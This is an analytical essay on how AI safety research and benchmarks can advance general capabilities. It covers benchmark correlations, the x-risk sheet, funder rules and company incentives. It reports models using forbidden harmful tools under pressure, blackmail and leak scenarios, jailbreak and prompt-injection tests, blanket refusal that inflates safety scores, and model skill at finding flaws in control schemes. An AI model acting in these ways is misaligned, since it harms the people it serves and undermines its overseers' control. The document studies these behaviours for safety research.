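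The later results differ most on tests of what models choose to do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 5,874 tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each task came with a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one. The researchers told the model that both tools would finish the task, but the safe one always returned an error. They then sent up to 12 messages that put the model under growing pressure, for example from a deadline, and recorded whether it ever used the harmful tool.

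The benchmark is designed to separate what a model is inclined to do from what it can do. OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool in 10.5% of tasks and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Models' safety scores had a correlation of about 0.10 with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and how well they resisted jailbreaks. They first tested models from their original panel, then added newer models and others they had left out. The table compares these results with those from 2024 and shows all correlations as decimals.

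| What the benchmark tests | Ren and colleagues, chat models | Later studies |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising wrong or risky behaviour | 0.82 (ETHICS) | 0.76 (R-Judge F1, 20 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 | 0.08 (21 models), 0.34 (41 models) |
| Avoiding harmful choices | −0.50 (MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games) | −0.44 (blackmail and leaks, 21 models), −0.16 (same test, 40 models), 0.10 (PropensityBench, 12 models) |

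The first row is stable, but in the other two rows the later figures are mostly closer to zero or positive. Newer models may have had better safety training, which would weaken the link between capability and compliance with harmful requests. The evidence that this link has changed is weak. Wang and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of the shifts between their smaller and larger samples. With only 12 models, the PropensityBench figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The studies also measured capability in different ways, and LMArena ratings reflect what people like as well as what models can do.

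AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent tests whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in what its tools return. From the scores that Wang and colleagues list for 18 models, AgentHarm's rank correlation with GPQA works out at about 0.1 and InjecAgent's at about 0.3. Both would count as low under the 2024 cutoff.

### Correlation and cause

Ren and colleagues write that if a safety benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability across models, the benchmark probably measures capability. Safety training can also produce a high correlation, even if capability itself has no effect on the scores, because newer models are usually both more capable and more heavily trained for safety.

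Suppose three older models have capability ranks of 1, 2 and 3 and safety ranks of 2, 3 and 1. Three newer models, with more safety training, have capability ranks of 4, 5 and 6 and safety ranks of 5, 6 and 4. Within each generation, the correlation between capability and safety ranks is −0.5. Across all six models it is 0.66, which makes the benchmark look as if it tracks capability.

Safety training can also make a benchmark correlate with general capability when it previously did not. If developers learned to remove dangerous knowledge from their most capable models, WMDP scores would begin to rise with capability even though the questions were the same. Ren and colleagues would welcome that, because they argue that the best safety techniques make safety improve automatically as models grow. They recommend measuring the correlations again whenever training methods change. A high correlation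 may therefore result from successful safety research, and a funder who treats it as a warning sign could penalise the benchmark for that success.

Base models have had little or no safety training, so they offer a partial check on whether differences in safety training explain the correlations with general capability. Among base models, the correlation is still 69.7% for TruthfulQA, 70.3% for ETHICS and 80.4% for GPQA, so those differences can't explain most of the link for these benchmarks. For jailbreaks written by people, however, the correlation is −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. More capable base models are probably better at doing whatever a prompt asks, including harmful things, and chat training weakens that tendency. The figure for chat models depends heavily on how their developers trained them.

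The correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability can depend heavily on which models are tested. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report a correlation of −41.8% between ordinary accuracy and resistance to adversarial attacks. Many of these classifiers share a few designs and differ mainly in how strongly their developers trained them against such attacks. Stronger adversarial training usually makes a classifier more robust but less accurate. The negative correlation may therefore reflect this trade-off more than what happens as classifiers become more capable.

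Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. Wang and colleagues did this for six developers with at least four models each. The correlation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on their developer. These averages are rough because there were so few models per developer, but they suggest that a developer's choices matter at least as much as capability for these behaviours.

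Even if greater capability raises a model's safety score, raising the score doesn't necessarily increase capability. A team could improve a model's TruthfulQA answers by teaching it more facts, which would probably help with other tasks. It could also train the model to decline questions it can't answer, which would help much less. The benchmark's correlation with capabilities is the same for both projects, so a researcher has to look at the method to judge how much each would advance capabilities.

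### How much the choice of models matters

Wang and colleagues report that two of their correlations shrank as they added models. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 in their first nine models but 0.16 with 20. In an early sample of seven, models that did well on R-Judge specificity tended to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, and the researchers initially interpreted this as a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size.

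The range of models in the sample matters as well as the number. The 2024 sample of chat models includes very weak ones, which tends to raise the correlations. Among the best models of a given year, differences in scores on the same benchmark might have little to do with capability. A project to improve the best models needs a correlation calculated on similar models, but there are few of these, so the estimate will be noisy.

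This also makes the correlation easy to manipulate. Designers who want a low correlation for a new benchmark can include more models with unusually strong safety training, or leave out the weakest models. A fixed public list of models would make that harder. Desai and colleagues have released their models' scores, so designers can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results without repeating the whole study. The study took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips.

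### Why a low correlation is not enough

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low capabilities correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. A benchmark that assigned safety scores at random would have a correlation of about zero. So would one on which nearly every model gets full marks, because the remaining small differences are mostly noise.

R-Judge shows how preferring scores with low correlations to general capability can mislead. Specificity has the lowest correlation of its three main scores, but a model that calls every record safe gets a perfect specificity of 1. F1 can instead favor a model that calls every record unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, such a model gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

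Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so both of these tricks score only 0.5. It is the best of the three scores for most purposes, but its correlation with MMLU is 0.71, which would count against it under the 2024 cutoff. Recognising danger in a record of an agent's work takes some understanding of what the agent is doing, so more capable models will probably always do better on a good test of that skill.

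Refusal tests have a similar weakness. A model can score well on them by refusing almost everything, which requires no capability and so keeps the correlation with general capability low. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that refusing almost everything can also raise a model's average score across several safety benchmarks.

Agreement with another test of the same behaviour is a better sign of a benchmark's quality than a low correlation with capabilities, which cannot show on its own that the benchmark measures anything real. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores. Some correlation is expected because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and the 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97). The result is still evidence that AgentHarm measures something real besides capability.

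### Using a correlated benchmark on a fixed model

A researcher can still use a benchmark with a high capabilities correlation by comparing a model before and after a change in training. For example, the Brier score works well enough for comparing two calibration methods on one model, as long as the model's accuracy stays about the same. If accuracy changes too, the researcher can calculate the differential gain instead. A high correlation can help here, because when scores closely follow capability, it is easier to see that a method has done better than expected from capability alone.

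Ren and colleagues reply that such rules don't last. Early research on robustness to blurred and noisy photographs used scores that controlled for a classifier's ordinary accuracy, but later work shifted toward scores that mostly follow accuracy. BBQ includes questions with a clear answer as a comparison for its ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise their scores by any means that works, including making the model more capable.

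They concede that the rule has held in some areas, such as anomaly detection, where researchers commonly keep the classifier fixed. They prefer to build the control into the metric, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement part of the Brier score. This is possible when a metric can be cleanly split mathematically, but nobody has a similar formula for removing general knowledge from a test of truthfulness.

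The reply applies most strongly to published leaderboards and company announcements. A researcher screening a single project can keep the model fixed, and a funder can ask for capability scores alongside the safety results. Neither can control how others use a benchmark once it is public. GPQA, for example, was designed to support experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and Wang and colleagues now use it as half of their measure of capability.

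## Choosing methods and topics expected to leave capabilities unchanged

A new proposal has no test results yet, so researchers and funders often have to judge it from its description. They can ask what the project is meant to improve and how, and prefer targets and methods that have no clear way of making a model more capable in general. This check takes little effort and can be done while the project can still change, but it relies on predicting the project's effects.

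Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers can be selective about what they work on, because there is enough important and neglected work for them to make progress without advancing general capabilities. They list 12 research problems, from anomaly detection to cooperation between AI systems.

### Narrowing the target

Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Suppose a model internally represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and gives that answer with 99% confidence. The answer is wrong and the confidence is too high, but the model is honest because it reports what it represents as true. A researcher could add knowledge by teaching the model that the capital is Canberra. Calibration training would instead lower its confidence on questions like this one. Honesty training wouldn't change this answer, but it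 would matter if the model represented Canberra as correct and answered Sydney because the user seemed to expect it.

Dropping accuracy from the target removes the most direct route to a more capable model, but work on the other two goals can still have side effects. When a model stops repeating its users' mistakes, for example, its accuracy on those questions rises even though it has learned nothing new. In a series of posts on "pragmatic AI safety", Hendrycks also warns that lie detection could uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally show, which developers might then use to get more advanced behaviour out of it. Techniques that study a model's concept of truth, instead of querying what it knows, might avoid this.

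Hendrycks and Mazeika narrow other topics in the same way. In computer security, they favour programs that detect malicious software over automated penetration testers, which break into systems to find weaknesses, because attackers could repurpose the testers. For AI systems that do moral philosophy, they want researchers to use the systems' existing abilities and avoid improving general research skills. This may be hard. Hendrycks concedes that poorly directed work on the topic could greatly advance capabilities, and a model that produces original philosophical arguments would probably reason better about other subjects too.

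Hendrycks and Mazeika are least sure about the topic of AI that helps political leaders make decisions. It could include superhuman forecasting of world events, and prediction is a general capability. They call the topic tentative and say it would be less worthwhile if its side effects on capabilities proved hard to avoid.

### Learning values instead of task preferences

Preference training can make a model more capable because people prefer smarter answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the model learns task preferences, such as a preference for one summary over another, and object to calling these human values.

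They would rather have models learn values that change little across tasks and over time. These include intrinsic goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and normative factors, such as impartiality, which bear on whether an action is right. Learning to recognise a broken promise doesn't make a model better at summarising reports or writing code.

Values and capabilities are harder to separate for consequentialist theories, in which the rightness of an action depends on its results. A model has to predict an action's results before it can evaluate the action, so a researcher might be tempted to build a better predictor. Hendrycks recommends relying on the predictive ability that models already have.

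Choosing a safety topic doesn't by itself prevent a project from advancing capabilities. Ren and colleagues found that scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral norms, correlate closely with general capability. This suggests that a team could raise its ETHICS score just by training a more capable model, so a cautious researcher has to restrict the method as well as the topic.

Some critics reject the topic itself. Hendrycks lists the objection that ethics is too unsettled to leave to a machine and that learning people's preferences would be better than building in explicit moral theories.

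### Working on a fixed model

The surest way to restrict the method is to leave the model unchanged and only read information out of it. Many anomaly detectors and calibration methods do this. One common calibration method divides the model's scores for the possible answers by a single number before turning them into probabilities. If two answers have scores of 3 and 1, the model gives the first a probability of 88%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers this to 73%, but the first answer is still the more probable, so accuracy can't change.

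Hendrycks goes through safety topics one at a time and predicts how each will affect capabilities. The table gives six of them.

| Topic | Why capability gains seem unlikely | Exception or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (avoiding more power than a task needs) | It restricts the model's options, which lowers capability | None given |
| Honesty | It leaves out accuracy | Lie detection may expose hidden knowledge |
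| Adversarial robustness | For images, nearly all methods fail to raise ordinary accuracy | Adversarial text examples written by people seem to improve language models |
| Anomaly detection | Most methods use a fixed model | Some methods retrain the model, but with little general benefit |
| Trojans (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | Attack methods are too specialised to transfer | None given |
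| Transparency (understanding how a model works) | Its findings have not helped researchers improve models | Studying how capability grows with scale could help developers |

The reasons differ in strength. A fixed model can't become more accurate, whatever the researchers learn from it. The prediction about transparency is based only on the field's record until then, and the designers of H3 later drew on interpretability research.

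### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned these considerations into a questionnaire, called an x-risk sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. X-risk is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently limit humanity's potential. The first eight of the 15 questions cover how the work might make advanced AI safer, and questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers answer questions 9 and 10 in writing and tick a box for each of the other four if the answer is yes.

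| Question | What it asks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Gets authors to make their case and anticipate objections |
| 10. Red teaming | How could the work speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer? | Gets authors to look for drawbacks |
| 11. General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? | Finds clear capabilities externalities |
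| 12. General goals | Does it improve, or help research on, any of 19 goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning and planning? | Finds clear capabilities externalities |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Do general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | Finds skills that tend to come with intelligence |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does it advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of them? | Finds relatively large externalities |

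Question 13 resembles the capabilities correlation but uses evidence from people instead of AI models, so researchers can answer it before any model can do the task. However, some safety properties, such as resistance to jailbreaks, have no close human equivalent.

Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer determines whether a project reduces existential risk. A tick in any of the four boxes is evidence against the project, but the project's authors can explain it under question 15.

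### Adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five published papers, two of which they had helped write. One sheet covers *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which made a form of adversarial training standard. This method searches for the small changes to each training image that most increase the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered images.

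This makes the classifier harder to fool, but it also makes it less accurate on ordinary images and takes considerably more computation to train. Question 9 is therefore easy to answer, because safety goes up and capability goes down. For question 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika note that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They still left the boxes for questions 11 and 12 empty because they considered that improvement a one-off with little room for further gains, and it wasn't part of the paper.

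Other accounts of adversarial training for language models disagree about its side effects. Hendrycks reports that automated attacks on text do little for general performance, while adversarial examples written by people seem to improve it. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, describes adversarial training as degrading the general capabilities of large language models in its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025). These accounts use the same name for different procedures, so a researcher predicting the side effects has to specify the kind of attack and model.

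The sheet also shows a drawback of choosing methods that lower capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked question 8, which asks whether an approach trades off strongly against capability or economic value. They note that most practical image classifiers do without adversarial training because of its downsides.

### The Jiminy Cricket by-product

One of the two sheets for their own work covers *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), which tests the moral behaviour of AI agents in 25 text adventure games, where a player types commands to explore a world and solve puzzles. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking actions such as theft and murder. The games often encourage such actions. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

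The agent in the study used the language model GPT-2 to suggest actions and learned a value for each one. The researchers then added what they call an artificial conscience, a second language model that they had trained to recognise immoral acts. If this model's immorality score for an action was above a threshold, they lowered the action's value:

adjusted value = learned value − 10

This penalty is large enough to rule out almost any action that the second model flags. The agent's immorality score, which adds up the severity of its harmful acts, fell from 3.13 to 1.90. Its share of the available points barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. The conscience therefore seems to leave capabilities unchanged, but an agent that wins less than 4% of the points is a poor test of how much the conscience would lower a skilled player's score.

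The by-product came from speeding up the experiments. The researchers tested each method on 25 games from five starting points, or 125 experiments per method. Generating actions with GPT-2 took more time and memory than any other step, so they removed redundant computation from the GPT-2 code in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library. Generating actions then took a third of the computation, and the total running time fell by 28%, enough to run about 39% more experiments in the same time.

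Hendrycks and colleagues also made several small changes to the agent to make it learn faster. In the game Zork I, these changes raised its score after 15,000 training steps from 28.55 to 31.31.

Under question 10 of the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika disclose the faster library code and say it contributes to general capabilities research. But they leave the box for question 12 empty, because the code was a minor part of the work and other tools already offered similar speedups. They don't mention the changes that made the agent a better player. Efficiency and sequential decision-making are both on the list of general goals, so a literal reading of question 12 would require a tick for either improvement.

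Their argument about the library is reasonable. If other tools offered similar speedups, the counterfactual effect was probably small. But question 12 isn't about how large an effect is or whether it would have happened anyway.

### Judging one's own work

The other paper Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write is *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. In its sheet, they say that anomaly detection might improve active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it will learn from. They left question 12 unticked because the two fields had influenced each other little so far. In three of the five sheets, they describe a possible benefit to capabilities and explain why it doesn't merit a tick.

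They had little choice, because the 19 general goals include classification, optimisation and efficiency. If authors ticked the box whenever it literally applied, most machine learning papers would be flagged, including many false alarms, which are projects that would not have advanced capabilities. If authors tick the box only when they expect a large effect, they have to judge their own work, and they have an interest in leaving the box empty.

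Having someone else answer question 10 would help, because authors are poorly placed to find faults in their own projects. A written sheet also gives readers something to dispute. The explanation for Jiminy Cricket is useful even to a reader who would have ticked the box, because it describes the by-product and gives the reason for discounting it.

An outside reviewer would still struggle to predict by-products from a proposal. Someone who read that Jiminy Cricket tests moral behaviour would not guess that the team would speed up a language model, which it did because it had many experiments to run. Teams often treat this kind of engineering as just a means of getting results. By-products are therefore a likely source of misses, which are projects that pass a screen but do advance capabilities. Researchers could catch more of them by answering the screening questions again before publication,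 when they can still decide which code to release.

### How funders have written the rule

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for making machine learning systems safer. Its solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

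NSF excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. The rule would exclude, for example, a project to make a self-driving car safer only by making its vision system more accurate. It is similar to question 14 on the x-risk sheet.

*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a LessWrong post announcing the programme, described research with high capabilities externalities as explicitly out of scope. A commenter disagreed, arguing that NSF had excluded only work that makes systems safer by making them less incompetent on standard measures. A project could still improve a model's situational awareness, meaning its understanding of itself and its circumstances, or produce tools or insights more useful for capabilities than for safety.

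The commenter's reading fits the wording better. The word "primarily" concerns how a project improves safety, not how much it advances capabilities. In the earlier example, one method adds 6 safety points and 8 capability points. With a slope of 0.5, 4 of the 6 safety points come from greater capability, so NSF would exclude it. A method that adds 20 safety points and the same 8 capability points would qualify, because only 4 of the 20 come from greater capability. The second method makes much more differential progress, but its capabilities externality is just as large.

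Every applicant also had to write special sections on the system's components, the rationale for the safety goals, the safety plan and how the team would validate its techniques. None of these sections covered the project's effect on general capabilities, so reviewers might have had little information about that effect.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, though Hendrycks thinks capability gains are easy to avoid in adversarial robustness research, at least for images. A screen for capability-neutral topics would therefore favour some work that the programme excluded and flag some that it accepted.

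Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) took a different approach in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million and steered applicants by listing 21 research areas and marking the funder's favourites. Its closest equivalent to NSF's rule applied to one area, the study of jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour. Applicants in that area had to study cases in which a model competently pursues a harmful goal, not cases in which it makes a mistake or misunderstands. Open Philanthropy expected mistakes and misunderstandings to go away as developers made their models more capable in general.

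That condition directs money toward problems that ordinary progress is unlikely to solve, but it doesn't limit how much a solution may advance capabilities. Some of the 21 areas would probably have boxes ticked on an x-risk sheet. One of the favourites includes capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it has but doesn't normally use. Hendrycks had warned that lie detection could have a similar side effect.

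Another area is training models that are very weak when they answer immediately but much stronger when they reason at length in writing. Open Philanthropy suggests that such models could be safer because they would do more of their reasoning in natural language. But reasoning is one of the general goals in question 12, and a technique that strengthens written reasoning could be useful to any developer.

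Open Philanthropy said that applicants proposing new tests of competent misbehaviour would ideally also measure any degradation of general capabilities. Like other checks that look only for losses, this one could miss unintended gains in capabilities.

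## Asking whether AI companies would want the result

Another quick way to screen a proposal is to ask whether an AI company would want the result. People often mean two different things by this. They may be asking whether a company would want the result for its products, and a yes is then a warning that the project may advance capabilities, because companies pay for capability. Or they may be asking whether a company would do the work anyway, in which case a yes suggests that the project would make little difference, good or bad.

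Suppose a team proposes a method that stops language models from inventing facts. Every company that sells a chatbot would want it, so a reviewer who asks whether companies want the result flags the project, because a model that invents fewer facts may simply know more. The reviewer would approve the same project if the question were whether companies would do the work anyway. If a company would have found the method three months later, publishing it brings the capability gain forward by at most three months.

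A funder may still turn the project down as a waste of money, because the safety gain also comes only three months early.

It helps to ask separately how soon companies would have achieved the safety gain and the capability gain without the project. Suppose a project's method teaches a model more facts and also teaches it to admit when it is unsure. If companies would have taught it the facts within a month but would not have worked on admitting uncertainty for two years, nearly all of the project's effect is on safety. If they were about to teach it to admit uncertainty but would have needed two years to find the technique that teaches the extra facts, the project mostly advances capabilities.

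*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post on AI alignment, rejects the excuse that others will soon do the same work. It argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI should need much stronger reasons for speeding up public progress. The post is about people who advance capabilities on purpose, so it applies less directly to projects that do so as a side effect. But speeding up capabilities by three months still does harm, and the harm could add up if many teams used this excuse.

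### Why a safety method needs demand

A safety method protects people only if developers use it, so a funder who rejected everything that companies want would be left with the methods companies are least likely to adopt, such as adversarial training for image classifiers.

*Notes* (Tan, 2026) suggests thinking of the leading companies as rushing toward artificial general intelligence with a limited safety budget, which they divide according to how important and how solvable each problem looks. Researchers outside the companies can then influence them by showing that a problem is more important, or easier to solve, than the companies thought. If this is right, a large part of an outside researcher's job is creating demand for safety work within the companies.

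A reviewer therefore has to ask why a company would want the result. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Only usefulness suggests a gain in capability. Unlearning, for example, removes chosen information from a trained model. Companies have a legal reason to want it because European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Delaney and colleagues don't expect unlearning to make models more useful, except by allowing companies to deploy them in more places.

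### The alignment tax and the case for a negative one

If the alignment tax is zero, a company has no reason to prefer the unsafe version of a system. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post, argues that researchers should hope for even better methods, which make a system more capable by making it safer.

According to the post, financial incentives will keep pushing companies toward more capable AI systems regardless of warnings about the risks. Companies could use a safety method with no tax without putting themselves at a disadvantage, but they would use one with a negative tax even if they didn't care about safety. The ideal technique would remove the existential risk and be something companies needed to stay competitive. This strategy therefore aims for strong demand from companies, which a cautious reviewer would treat as a warning.

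The post's main example is preference training, which all the leading companies adopted. It quotes a 2022 result from Anthropic, in which alignment training made large models more capable but made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable. A test on a small model may therefore show a loss of capability where a large model would show a gain.

Another example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that did about four times as well on a difficult jailbreak test. The post attributes this to rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. This is weaker support, because OpenAI built o1 mainly to reason better, and the idea of differential progress was meant to exclude capability gains that also raise a safety score.

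One commenter on the post objected that preference training rewards answers for being both helpful and harmless, and that only this combination makes it seem to add safety without reducing capability. A company that told raters to reward only helpfulness would probably get a more capable model still. That would mean that training for harmlessness reduces capability, and that the gain from training for helpfulness hides the loss. The same commenter had proposed that AI agents think through the consequences of an action before taking it. Including ethical consequences in that check, along with cost and effectiveness, slows the agent slightly every time it acts.

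The post's authors replied that some techniques can serve either purpose, but that the capability gain from preference training is part of how it works. They also thought the difference between GPT-4 and its base version was far too large for refusals to affect the comparison much.

A second commenter pointed out that a company compares a safety method with other uses of the same money. If ordinary capability work would have achieved more, the safety method still carries a tax. The calibration method that Damani and colleagues tested seems to have a large negative tax compared with the starting model, but the tax would be small and positive for a company that already planned ordinary reasoning training.

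The most serious objection is that "alignment tax" can mean several things. Alignment work may make AI products more useful on average, while a transformative AI system is still harder to build safely than dangerously. The authors accepted this point. Companies could therefore adopt every method with a negative tax and still neglect the expensive work that later systems need. The authors also said that it would be unwise to keep advancing capabilities without robust techniques of this kind.

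### Commercial value and general capability

Hendrycks separates commercial value from general capability, which avoids some of the conflict between demand and caution. In an online discussion, a researcher known for early work on human feedback disputed his claim that research on honesty and some kinds of robustness has few side effects on capabilities. The researcher argued that companies were held back from using AI in many products because it was unreliable and confidently stated falsehoods, so fixing those faults would have great commercial value.

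Hendrycks answered that making a product more valuable isn't the same as improving general capabilities such as reasoning and planning. He agreed that safety work could bring dangerous AI sooner by encouraging deployment, but considered this effect very small compared with the effect of direct work on capabilities. He added that anyone who rejected research on these grounds would also have to stop talking about existential risk, since that draws attention and investment to AI too.

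When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to their safety training data, their model refused far fewer such requests. This made it a much better product, because customers get nothing useful when a model refuses a harmless request. However, the model probably gained few new abilities. Companies would want this result, but a reviewer who took that as a sign of greater capability would be mistaken.

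Safety and capabilities are harder to separate for chatbots in general. Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions, which are close to what chatbot customers pay for. A reviewer can ask whether customers would pay more because the model can do more, or because they would trust it with things it can already do. Capability tests can help answer this once a method is finished, but a reviewer of a proposal has to guess.

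### The redundancy argument

If companies are already working as hard as they can on a skill, an outsider who improves it by accident changes very little. Two writers on LessWrong disagreed about this argument in 2026. One opposed deliberately speeding up skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning. The other, most likely Caspar Oesterheld of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought such work worthwhile. Oesterheld created most of the 407 questions in a test of reasoning about decision theory that Anthropic describes on its research blog.

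The defender isn't very worried about side effects on generic skills, such as the ability to do AI research, because companies already train those directly. Adding people to an already crowded field helps less. The researcher who debated Hendrycks had roughly estimated that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, partly because computing power also limits progress.

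Safety teams can also rule out projects that would duplicate other people's work. For example, a team gains little by being the first to discover a good general training technique, because other researchers or a later AI model will probably discover it anyway.

The defender worries more about skills that would help an AI system take over but that companies have little reason to train. One example is finding flaws in control schemes, which are meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Since nobody is trying to make models better at this, a small team could accidentally improve this skill a lot. A reviewer who asks only whether companies would want the result could be reassured by the lack of demand, when it should prompt a closer look.

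To use the redundancy argument, researchers also need some idea of which skills companies neglect. Emery Cooper, who works on the same set of reasoning tests, gives a reason to think philosophical reasoning is one of them. Current training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at tasks where nobody can check the answer by experiment or proof. But Cooper's team developed the tests with Anthropic, so at least one company cares about the skill.

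The critic objected that supporters of this work tend to rely on three claims that are hard to hold together:

1. Outsiders can readily improve the skills that alignment research needs.
2. Those skills overlap with general capabilities.
3. Companies have already found the easy improvements in general capabilities.

If the first two claims are true, outsiders should also be able to find easy improvements in general capabilities, which contradicts the third. A supporter could avoid the contradiction by denying that the two kinds of skill overlap, but the critic doubts that anyone can separate them cleanly. Prompting models to think step by step looked like a minor trick for getting better answers, but it contributed to the development of reasoning models.

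The defender replied with an example about Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. A speaker of Ainu could make language models much better at it. Debating ethics in Ainu takes most of the same skills as debating in English, but the speaker's work would do almost nothing to improve how models debate in English. All three claims can therefore be true, as long as general skills help with the narrow task but work on the narrow task does little for general skills.

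The Ainu example shows that the claims are consistent, but philosophy may be a different kind of case. A model that is bad at Ainu mostly lacks knowledge of one language, while one that is bad at philosophy may lack the ability to handle unclear questions. That ability would also help it choose research directions or design new models.

The defender's evidence that philosophy is a narrow skill is mostly informal. Capabilities researchers had often told the defender that a proposed philosophy dataset wouldn't help much because it was too far from the tasks people use models for. Some older Claude models also made absurd mistakes on decision theory questions, such as treating 0 as greater than 1, which the defender didn't remember seeing in other contexts. This suggests that a model can have a skill but fail to apply it in an unfamiliar subject. If so, training on that subject would improve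 the model there without improving it elsewhere.

The defender and the critic come closer to agreeing about techniques. The defender accepts that a new training technique usually works in other areas, and so prefers making datasets and tests or adapting existing techniques to philosophy. The critic fears that companies would copy a successful technique and use it to improve whatever skill they liked. The redundancy argument is therefore stronger for a dataset on a narrow subject than for a new method. It is also weaker for developers of open models, because the critic thinks outsiders may find it easier to improve those developers' best systems.

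### What companies have published

Reviewers can replace some of the guesswork about companies' interests by counting the papers those companies publish. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in one category and considered how the work might make a company's products more useful.

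| Research area | Papers | Likely effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Large, since models respond better to requests |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | Indirect, through better understanding of how to design models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | May give insights into making models more capable |
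| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Could reduce usefulness by restricting how agents pursue goals |
| Honest AI | 3 | Large, since false answers become rarer |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods) | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning | 2 | Little beyond wider deployment |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave for study) | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Some, as AI agents increasingly deal with one another |
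| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Little beyond wider deployment |

The largest category of papers is also one of the most useful to AI companies, which fits the idea that companies do the safety work that improves their products. But honest AI would also be very valuable to them and had only three papers, while interpretability had 19 even though its benefits are indirect.

The categories are also too broad to show whether a company would do a particular project anyway. Work on human feedback includes both ready-to-use methods and speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that would benefit them quickly, so a proposal on debate could be far less redundant than a count of 31 papers suggests.

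They predicted that companies would continue to give little attention to model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless their incentives changed. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They made these predictions to help other funders avoid paying for research that companies would do themselves.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a broader count, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It found 255 papers on safety and reliability among 1,272 company papers on generative AI (20%), and 438 among 3,140 university papers (14%). The companies' safety work was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, both of which were growing quickly. Problems that appear after deployment received little attention, and research on the safety of AI agents was absent even though companies were building more agents.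 These totals aren't comparable with the 80 papers in the earlier study because that study defined safety more narrowly.

### Where the question breaks down

Published papers show only the research that companies choose to share. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may keep safety research private because the same findings would help competitors build more capable models. Robustness results may also stay private because they could help attackers. Tan suspects that the leading companies have accumulated alignment research they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models. If so, outsiders know least about the safety work that overlaps most with capabilities, even though they most need to know what companies would do anyway in that area. The three papers on honesty could mean that companies had little interest in the topic, or that they were interested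 enough to keep their results private.

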